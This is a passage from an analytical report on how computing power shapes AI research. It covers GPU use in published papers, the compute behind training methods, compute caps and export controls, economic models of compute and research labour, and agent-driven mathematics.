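Median capacity rose from about 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and from set-ups of three to eight GPUs. Even in 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

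Computing capacity is far more concentrated among papers than citations or awards are. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capacity accounted for 84–90% of all reported capacity, but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited 10% for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Chen and colleagues then ranked each paper by citations against others on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference and team size. Ten times as much computing capacity was associated with a rank 3.5 places higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capacity to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. With a citation ranking that covered a broader field, the difference was 1.3 places and could be due to chance.

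Computing capacity alone explains little of the variation in influence between papers, most of which comes from factors nobody measured. The average difference associated with capacity is still sizeable. Ten times the capacity went with 61% more expected citations and a 3.8-percentage-point higher chance of being among the most-cited tenth of papers, compared with a usual chance of about 10%. These figures are larger than the associated change in citation rank because a few papers collect a huge share of all citations, and well-equipped teams write more of them.

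The comparison also covers only papers that passed peer review. If reviewers favour papers with many experiments, a team with little hardware needs a better idea to be accepted, and better ideas attract citations. The gap between well-equipped and poorly equipped teams would then look smaller than it is.

Evidence on whether papers that use more GPUs are more likely to be accepted is mixed. In the foundation-model study, papers that ICLR rejected had used fewer GPUs on average, but the accepted and rejected groups overlapped almost completely. mlhonk, a blogger who attended the vision conference, reported in *CVPR 2026 Recap* that acceptance there correlated strongly with the number of GPUs, and explained that teams with more GPUs can try more ideas until one works. This is one attendee's account, but vision may now depend more on computing power than the areas the older data cover.

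### Interpretability, security, benchmarks, vision and robotics

Interpretability researchers already write many papers with little compute, mainly because they can study open-weight models. More compute would probably affect the size of the models they study more than the number of papers they write. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute programs to prioritize interpretability, safety and security, arguing that companies have weak incentives to publish the flaws in their own products and that academics are more independent. Their argument is about which research is valuable, so it would hold even if these areas were less sensitive to compute than pre-training.

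In the foundation-model data, security papers had a lower median number of GPUs than papers on other subjects, but the difference could be due to chance. The figure may also be low because some of the computing happens elsewhere. A researcher who tests whether a commercial chatbot can be tricked into giving dangerous advice uses the company's servers and so has no GPUs to report. Chen and colleagues call this externally mediated compute, and their measure does not include it. Credits to use commercial models would help such a project more than a grant of GPU-hours.

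The two large datasets seem to give different results for benchmarks. The foundation-model study found no significant difference between benchmark papers and others, whereas Chen and colleagues found that language papers on resources and evaluation had well above the median capacity. Timing may explain part of this. Their median covers six years in which typical hardware became about 14 times as powerful, so a topic that grew late in the period will appear to have high capacity even if it was ordinary for its year. Timing doesn't fully explain the high capacity of papers on AI agents and models that write code, which stood out even when Chen and colleagues compared papers from the same year. Syntax and sentiment analysis were near the bottom. Writing a benchmark probably doesn't take much compute, but testing many large models on it does.

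Vision made up the smaller part of the foundation-model study, and the language study didn't cover it. CVPR's *Technical Program* lists both image and video generation and work that combines vision and language among the areas with the most submissions in 2026. Both areas use large models, so vision research has shifted towards work that needs more computing power.

Robotics is almost missing from these records. Ahmed and Wahed left it out of the AI conferences they studied, and neither dataset of GPU counts has a category for it. The only direct evidence comes from Besiroglu and colleagues' word counts, in which compute-related terms grew faster in industry abstracts than in academic ones, especially in robotics and reinforcement learning. This suggests that companies are moving towards larger-scale robotics research, but it doesn't show whether university robotics groups lack compute more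 than they lack robots.

### Why the correlations don't measure the effect of compute

Well-equipped groups usually have other advantages too, such as experienced staff, famous names and better data. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations and the standing of their institutions, the gain from ten times the capacity fell modestly, from 3.1 places to 2.7. They could not adjust for some other factors, such as the quality of the original idea.

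Successful researchers also gain access to more compute. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers ICLR accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. A researcher who writes a good paper at a university may therefore write the next one with a company's GPUs, and the better hardware will then be correlated in the data with talent the researcher already had.

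Many projects never appear in published papers. Five years after joining a top company, researchers published about 46% fewer AI papers than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues put the loss at roughly 1,000 AI papers a year, but caution that researchers may have published unusually heavily just before moving, which would make the drop look too large. Much of this missing work probably used a lot of compute, so published papers understate what well-equipped teams achieve. A university team that drops an idea for lack of GPUs also leaves no paper, which lowers the count of compute-heavy projects and removes cases that would show compute to be the binding constraint.

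Hardware also influences which topics people choose, as some of CSET's respondents said. If a researcher who lacks compute switches from pre-training to syntax and does well, comparing their papers only with other syntax papers makes the lack of compute look harmless. Adjusting for topic is reasonable for comparing similar papers, but it removes the effect that matters most for a policy meant to change what people work on.

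To separate these explanations, researchers need natural experiments, such as universities that received new machines at different times or Chinese labs after the 2022 export controls.

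## How much computing new training methods needed

In a count of papers, a minor benchmark counts as much as a paper introducing a new kind of neural network. Another way to judge how much research on training methods depends on compute is to estimate how much compute the inventors of the methods in leading models used. If they used little, a country or university with few chips could still find better algorithms.

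### The compute behind 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing was needed to develop pre-training methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to restrict advanced AI. The paper lists 36 methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, including those inherited from earlier versions. Both are open-weight models from 2024 whose developers described their training in detail. The methods include the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, and ways to split a model across many chips and to store its numbers with fewer digits.

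For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs, and noted the hardware's peak FLOP/s. The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in all, on one machine with eight chips. A single A100 could do that much in a day and a half at peak speed. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, nearly ten thousand times as much.

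Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP. Eight of these nine do the same arithmetic in a more efficient order or spread it over more chips. The trained model comes out mathematically identical, so the inventor can time a few training steps instead of training a full model. But the timing may need a lot of hardware. Experiments on ZeRO, which stops chips from storing duplicate copies of the same data during training, used machines equivalent to about 50 H100s. Another team used the equivalent of 1,500 A100s to test a way of splitting models across chips.

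Among the other 27 methods, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year, but FLOP/s per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more money on experiments.

### What a compute cap would have ruled out

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute any one researcher or company may use. It can limit total operations, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, or the hardware that someone may own. Barnett counted how many of the 36 methods would have fitted under caps of different sizes. A cap set at the FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out about half of them. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett also inferred that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, because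 those states already have enough hardware for this kind of work. These conclusions run against Barnett's own preference for slower AI development.

The figure of one half covers a period in which computing needs rose steeply. If chips achieve 25% of their peak speed, as assumed earlier, eight H100s can perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Only one of the 15 methods in Barnett's table from before 2022 used more than that, compared with seven of the eight from 2024. A cap at that level would have held up most of the 2024 work but had little effect in 2017.

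The hardware result also depends on incomplete data. Barnett's table gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 methods, and 14 of those fit under the eight-chip cap. Of the 13 without a figure, nine used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, so eight H100s would have needed between one and six years to run the same experiments. Barnett thinks the count overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers could run their chips for longer or design leaner experiments. That is a good argument if a project would take three weeks instead of one, but not if it would take six years.

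However, the figures measure the computing power researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and a company with a large cluster has little reason to limit the computing power it uses in a test. Some of the growth since 2017 probably reflects researchers having more money rather than working on harder problems.

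If the trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP (leaving out the methods that need almost none) and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A thousand H100s is about a fifth of the capacity that CSET estimated for the whole pilot of the US National AI Research Resource. Large companies in any country under export controls could afford that much for one project, but most universities could not.

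### Failures, closed labs and later tests

Barnett's figures, like the GPU numbers in published papers, leave out failed experiments, and there is little evidence on how much compute those use. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusual in reporting this. Failed runs, pilots and calibration took about 1,000 of the 48,000 H100 GPU-hours in the original version of the study. But that was a measurement project with most of its runs planned in advance, whereas researchers looking for a new architecture may discard dozens of candidates.

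If discovering a method took ten times the published amount of computing power once failed experiments were counted, the difference would equal about two and a half years of growth at Barnett's rate. A cap that looks harmless based on the published figures would then start to affect research about two and a half years earlier than expected from those figures.

Barnett's count also leaves out post-training methods and the later papers that test whether a method still works in larger models. It can't include methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic invented and kept secret, which may have needed more compute than the published ones because those companies work at the largest scale.

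### How much a method is worth

The cost of inventing a method says nothing about its value. The usual measure of value is the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{FLOP the old method needs}}{\text{FLOP the new method needs}}$$

The transformer's inventors reported their results on translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller of their two transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The gain is therefore

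$$\frac{7.7 \times 10^{19}}{3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 23$$

This is a lower bound, because the transformer also translated better. The inventors estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison but labels it English-to-French. It estimates the transformer's gain at between 20 and 50, with the upper figure coming from the larger transformer. It also makes similar estimates for six other methods and sorts all seven into two groups. Compute-independent methods help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent methods help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. The biggest gains all came from compute-dependent methods. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network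 in a steady range) and rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order), each gave a gain of about 1.7.

The researchers tested the idea by training two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, using nanoGPT, a compact public program for reproducing GPT-2. They trained each for 50,000 steps with a different method added, then compared how many steps it took to match the final error of a plain model.

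| Method added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods simplify attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. Sanderson and colleagues had classed them as compute-dependent, and both did better in the larger model. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in an order that uses the GPU's memory more efficiently. The measure counts operations, so FlashAttention scores about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

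The results only weakly support splitting the methods into "independent" and "dependent" ones. The three independent methods together lost about half their gain when the model doubled in size, and no dependent method showed a clear benefit at either size. Two of the gain figures also look wrong, because in the larger model multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the plain model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's formula. Both models are tiny, and neither was trained for the roughly 600,000 steps of a full run. The experiment does show that someone with very little compute can get a real improvement, and that a gain measured at one size is a poor guide to the gain at another.

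### Two changes that account for most of the gain

To study how gains from new training methods change with scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, expressed the gain as a function *f* of compute instead of a single number. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match it, and *f* can grow as *C* does.

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, later researchers tested individual improvements in a small transformer, and most made training less than twice as efficient. The improvements also overlapped. Four refinements to the transformer since 2017 would have made training 3.55 times as efficient if their separate gains multiplied, but the measured figure was 1.33. All the tested improvements,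 together with the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at the smallest scale.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and fitted a curve to the prediction error *L*:

$$L - 1.9 = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

Here 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can get below, and *α* measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. *α* was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

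The second change was in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers published one rule in 2020 (the Kaplan rule), and DeepMind researchers published a better one in 2022 (Chinchilla) that puts more into data. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴, so researchers with a small compute budget would hardly notice the difference.

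Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the new rule for dividing compute, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Because these gains multiply, to a total of about 3,360-fold, they measure each change's share on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the total. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

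The direction of this result is more convincing than the numbers. The experiments ran for three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the LSTM results stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude and that scale-dependence may vary with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes still accounted for most of it.

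They probably underestimated the scale-dependent share by assuming a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies that put the gain at 7 and 20 and found that it kept growing with compute.

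A lab with few chips may still gain a lot by improving its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of the model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 on a set of question-answering tests, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. This is compatible with the result of Gundlach and colleagues, who left data out of their total and whose largest item, the transformer, dates from before 2019. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text.

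### Discovering, proving and exploiting a method

Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow it substantially, and Sanderson and colleagues expect controls to slow it without stopping it. They disagree partly because a new method goes through three stages that need different amounts of compute.

Discovering a method means having the idea and getting a first result. This can take little computing power, as it did for the transformer. Barnett mostly measured this step, which a follower can also skip by reading other people's papers.

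To prove a method, developers check that it still works in a large model before using it in an expensive training run. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who says researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then run larger tests on those that still work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Publishing a method doesn't remove the need for these tests. Barnett's table includes fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. Its inventors used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2022, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² in 2024 to check it for its own models.

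A training method helps only if the model is large enough to benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352 applies only to training at the scale of 2023. The three methods below show that the computing needed to discover a method can be quite unrelated to the scale at which it becomes useful.

| Method | FLOP in the original paper | Gain at small scale | Gain at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
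| Transformer, replacing the LSTM | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.9, including later refinements | 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rotary embeddings | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.87 in a 50-million-parameter model | 1.35 in a 110-million-parameter model |

*Sources: Barnett for the FLOP; Gundlach and colleagues for the first two rows of gains; Sanderson and colleagues for the third.*

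Export controls should therefore hurt exploitation most and discovery least, with proof somewhere between. These controls limit a whole country's supply of chips, whereas Barnett's caps apply to each lab separately. A country can have enough chips for one experiment on 1,000 GPUs but too few for fifty teams to each run one while companies train models and serve customers. Sanderson and colleagues note that even for methods that work at any scale, a lab with more compute can test more candidates, so it may also find more of the ones that need little compute. Economists have tried to model whether extra researchers could make up for fewer experiments. Sanderson and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that controls can't stop progress, because it took far fewer GPU-hours to train than a comparable Meta model. But we can't tell from one model how much faster the lab would have progressed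 with more chips.

Past gains are also an uncertain guide to future ones, because the transformer has already been invented and every serious lab uses it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a series of ever-larger transformers appears to show rapid algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with another transformer. A lab with a fixed stock of chips keeps its gain from the transformer, but it would fall behind if the next big method works only at a scale it can't reach. Nobody can tell in advance whether that will happen.

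The same disagreement affects limits on the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and argues that governments would have to keep lowering any limit. Forethought replies that if most past gains came from scaling up, those estimates are too high for anyone held to a fixed amount of compute, and a limit would last longer. But Forethought also expects attempts to suppress research to work poorly while compute keeps growing, because more compute makes big discoveries easier to make as well as more valuable. It argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would notice.

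### Reinforcement learning

All three studies cover pre-training. Barnett thought that post-training methods might take less compute to develop, but warned that this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning. It has since changed, and research on reinforcement learning for language models now takes more compute than most of the methods Barnett listed did.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on recent Nvidia chips to compare training recipes. They screened changes with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the best combination with runs of 16,000, and finished with one of 100,000. They fitted the share of problems that a model solves, *R*, to a curve that rises and then levels off:

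$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Different methods had different ceilings, which is why a method can score higher than another in a small test but lower in a big one. Suppose two methods start from zero with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.6 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.33 to 0.24. The second overtakes it at 9,000, so a team that stopped testing at 4,000 would have picked the wrong method.

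Fitting the curve early can save some of this compute. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run to predict the rest, and the prediction was close. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, while those in coding and planning were less reliable. A lab that wants to know how a recipe behaves at 100,000 GPU-hours therefore still seems to need about 50,000.

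Reinforcement learning in games takes far less compute to study. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents in two simple game environments. Their small runs predicted the best settings and the final performance for runs with up to 100 times the compute. The largest run took 10¹⁹ FLOP, about nine hours on an A100 at peak speed, and set a record on one of the games. Searching for good settings took about ten times as much, or 10²⁰ FLOP, for 196 combinations with five repeats each at 10¹⁷ FLOP a run. A university group could afford both the search and the final run. Zheng and colleagues doubt that such predictable patterns exist in every environment, and they found an irregular stretch in one of their two games.

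Most academics cannot do language-model work on their own hardware. A 16,000-GPU-hour test would occupy the four GPUs of a typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey for more than five months, even if those GPUs were as fast as the ones Khatri and colleagues used. Khatri and colleagues say that relying on large experiments sidelines most of the academic community.

Some of this work needs few chips at once but many hours of computing. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that testing how an earlier stage of fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning took more than a million A100 GPU-hours. Each run fit on one machine with eight GPUs and took up to five days. A cap of eight chips would have allowed any single run, but one eight-GPU machine would have needed 14 years to complete them all. The main experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*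 were similar on a smaller scale, with 324 runs averaging about 100 GPU-hours each. A large public grant of GPU-hours on ordinary machines would suit this kind of post-training research.

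## Economic models of computing and research labour

The studies of training methods count the compute that inventors used, but they can't show whether more researchers could have made up for having less compute. Economists analyse this trade-off with a production function, a formula that relates the amounts of inputs to the amount of output. The toy lab in the first section was an extreme case, in which every project needed fixed amounts of compute and labour and neither could replace the other. Real labs are more flexible, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily they can replace one input with the other.

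### Substitutes and complements

In the most common formula, *Y* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and *a* sets the weight of compute:

$$Y = \left[aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right]^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *Y* = *K*<sup>*a*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*a*</sup>. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the one for the toy lab.

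Take a lab with *a* = 0.5 that starts with one unit of each input and so produces one unit of output. Its compute then falls to a tenth while its staff stays the same. If σ is 2, *r* is 0.5, and output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\sqrt{0.1} + 0.5\right)^2 \approx 0.43$$

If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, and output drops to 1/(5 + 0.5), or about 0.18. The table also shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute and how many researchers it would take to make up for the cut.

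| σ | Output after a tenfold cut | Output after a tenfold increase | Researchers needed to offset the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | No number is enough |
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | No number is enough |

When compute and labour are complements, restricting compute changes output far more than providing it does. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute divides output by 5.5, whereas a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8. Hiring can't make up the loss, because a lab with a tenth of its original compute could never produce more than a fifth of its original output, however many people it employed.

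This lesson applies to a lab that starts with a sensible balance of chips and people. A university group with plenty of students but only a tenth of the compute it could use produces 0.18 of what it would with enough compute, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise its output 5.5-fold. At the same value of σ, public provision can therefore do almost nothing for one group and greatly increase another's output.

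### What four companies' spending shows

Companies that could choose freely between chips and people leave evidence of σ in their budgets. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

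where *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, because researchers need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. Instead of raw compute, it counts how many experiments near the size of a company's largest models the company could run with its research compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a lab that doubled its staff without running more large experiments would make no faster progress.

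Neither estimate is solid. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio they took from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at one third for every company in every year, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the ratio could be badly wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

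The first estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that computing and labour are complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, yet it changed it completely. That is a reason to lean towards the second version for frontier labs, though not to believe that σ is exactly zero.

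The right version probably differs between research areas. If small experiments predict the results of large ones, researchers can save compute by designing better tests, and the first version is closer to the truth. The second fits better in areas where methods show gains only at scale.

### Reading compute sensitivity from a budget

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assumed that σ equals 1 instead of estimating it. Under this assumption, a well-run organisation spends a fraction *a* of its budget on capital such as computers, so *a* can be read from its accounts. They estimated *a* at about 0.20 for US research and development organisations. This would explain why the output of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. With *a* at 0.20, a tenfold cut in compute reduces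 output to 0.63 times its original level, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.6 times that level.

The figure describes American research organisations in general, where pay is the main cost, but AI developers spend a smaller share on pay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds went on compute, the same tenfold cut would reduce output to 22% of its original level. A theory group that buys little more than laptops would have an *a* close to zero, so the cut would barely affect its output.

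Budget shares are therefore a quick way to guess which areas are compute-sensitive, but they are reliable only for small changes, unless σ is 1. Using them also assumes that a group can move money freely and pays for its own machines. Many academics don't pay for theirs, so a low share in a university budget may only mean that somebody else does.

### Three uses of compute

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Unlike the older formula, their model also splits compute by purpose. Training compute makes the next model more capable, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs existing models that help with the research. Each could become the binding constraint if the others can't replace it, and each shortage would affect different areas. For example, too little training compute holds back frontier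 pre-training, while too little inference compute holds back any area that relies heavily on AI assistants.

Under the model, AI assistance would also speed up some areas more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking a result takes little compute. An AI system that rewrites a program to run a model faster can time the new version immediately, but testing a new architecture requires expensive training runs. Inference efficiency would then advance faster than architecture research until the slower area limited overall progress.

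Much of this work concerns whether a developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up its progress because each model helps to invent a better one, a question that matters for export controls. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9%, though the figure has been rising. The estimate is very rough, and the group found no public data on how much labs spend on inference for research.

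Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studied inference compute alone, leaving out training and experiments. In this model AI can do a share α of research tasks, people must do the rest, and the tasks are complements. Even with unlimited compute, output can't exceed

$$Y_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, not from data on research labs. With that value, unlimited compute raises output by at most 31% when AI can do a tenth of the tasks, about sixfold when it can do half, and more than 350-fold when it can do nine tenths. Better models therefore make extra chips more useful to the same group of people.

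Capability alone isn't enough, however, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI researchers, and giving them more kinds of work leaves fewer for each. Progress must also reduce the computing power each one needs. Tadepalli found that the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of simulations, but cautions that this is not the probability that one will happen. The model can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process, which is the main worry for a country short of chips.

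### When chips supply researchers

An AI agent is a model that works on tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Agents make it harder to separate compute from labour, the two inputs in the production function. In Whitfill and Wu's theoretical model, labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents that the lab's compute can run. Although researchers in the CSET survey ranked talent above compute, a lab can now meet some of its need for talent by renting chips to run agents.

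Suppose agents initially supply half of the lab's labour, and their number rises and falls with its compute. The last row describes an area with no experiments, such as mathematics on paper, where output equals the amount of labour.

| | Tenfold cut, people only | Tenfold cut, half agents | Tenfold increase, people only | Tenfold increase, half agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
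| σ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| σ near 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| No experiments | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Capable AI agents change the effect of providing compute more than the effect of restricting it. Without agents, a shortage of researchers soon limits the benefit of extra compute, but with agents, the extra compute also supplies labour. The argument that restriction hurts more than provision helps is therefore weaker when agents are capable, even where experiments and labour are strong complements. Mathematics, which is unaffected by the amount of compute without agents, becomes quite sensitive to it with them.

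These figures assume that an agent can do everything a person can, which overstates what agents contribute in most areas today. They are most accurate where a computer can check the finished work.

### Mathematics and theory

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, producing about 130 billion tokens of output. Writing the proof in Lean,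 a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits a calculation by Willison, a software developer and blogger, who used the public rate for GPT-6 Astra to price the tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted. The 300 billion tokens came to $15 million, and at the same rate the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. At $2 an hour per GPU, $6.5 million would rent 5,000 H100s for about 27 days, and 5,000 H100s is CSET's estimate for the whole pilot of the US National AI Research Resource. The comparison is loose, since public prices include a profit margin and OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model.

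A decade ago, no amount of spending on chips could have produced this proof. But one success doesn't show how much the result depended on compute, because nobody ran the same model with 1,000 agents to see whether it would have failed or only taken longer. OpenAI's work on a related problem suggests that scale isn't always necessary. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also break down, this time with no outside force. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's researchers also steered the effort. After seeing the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and passed the best ideas between groups.

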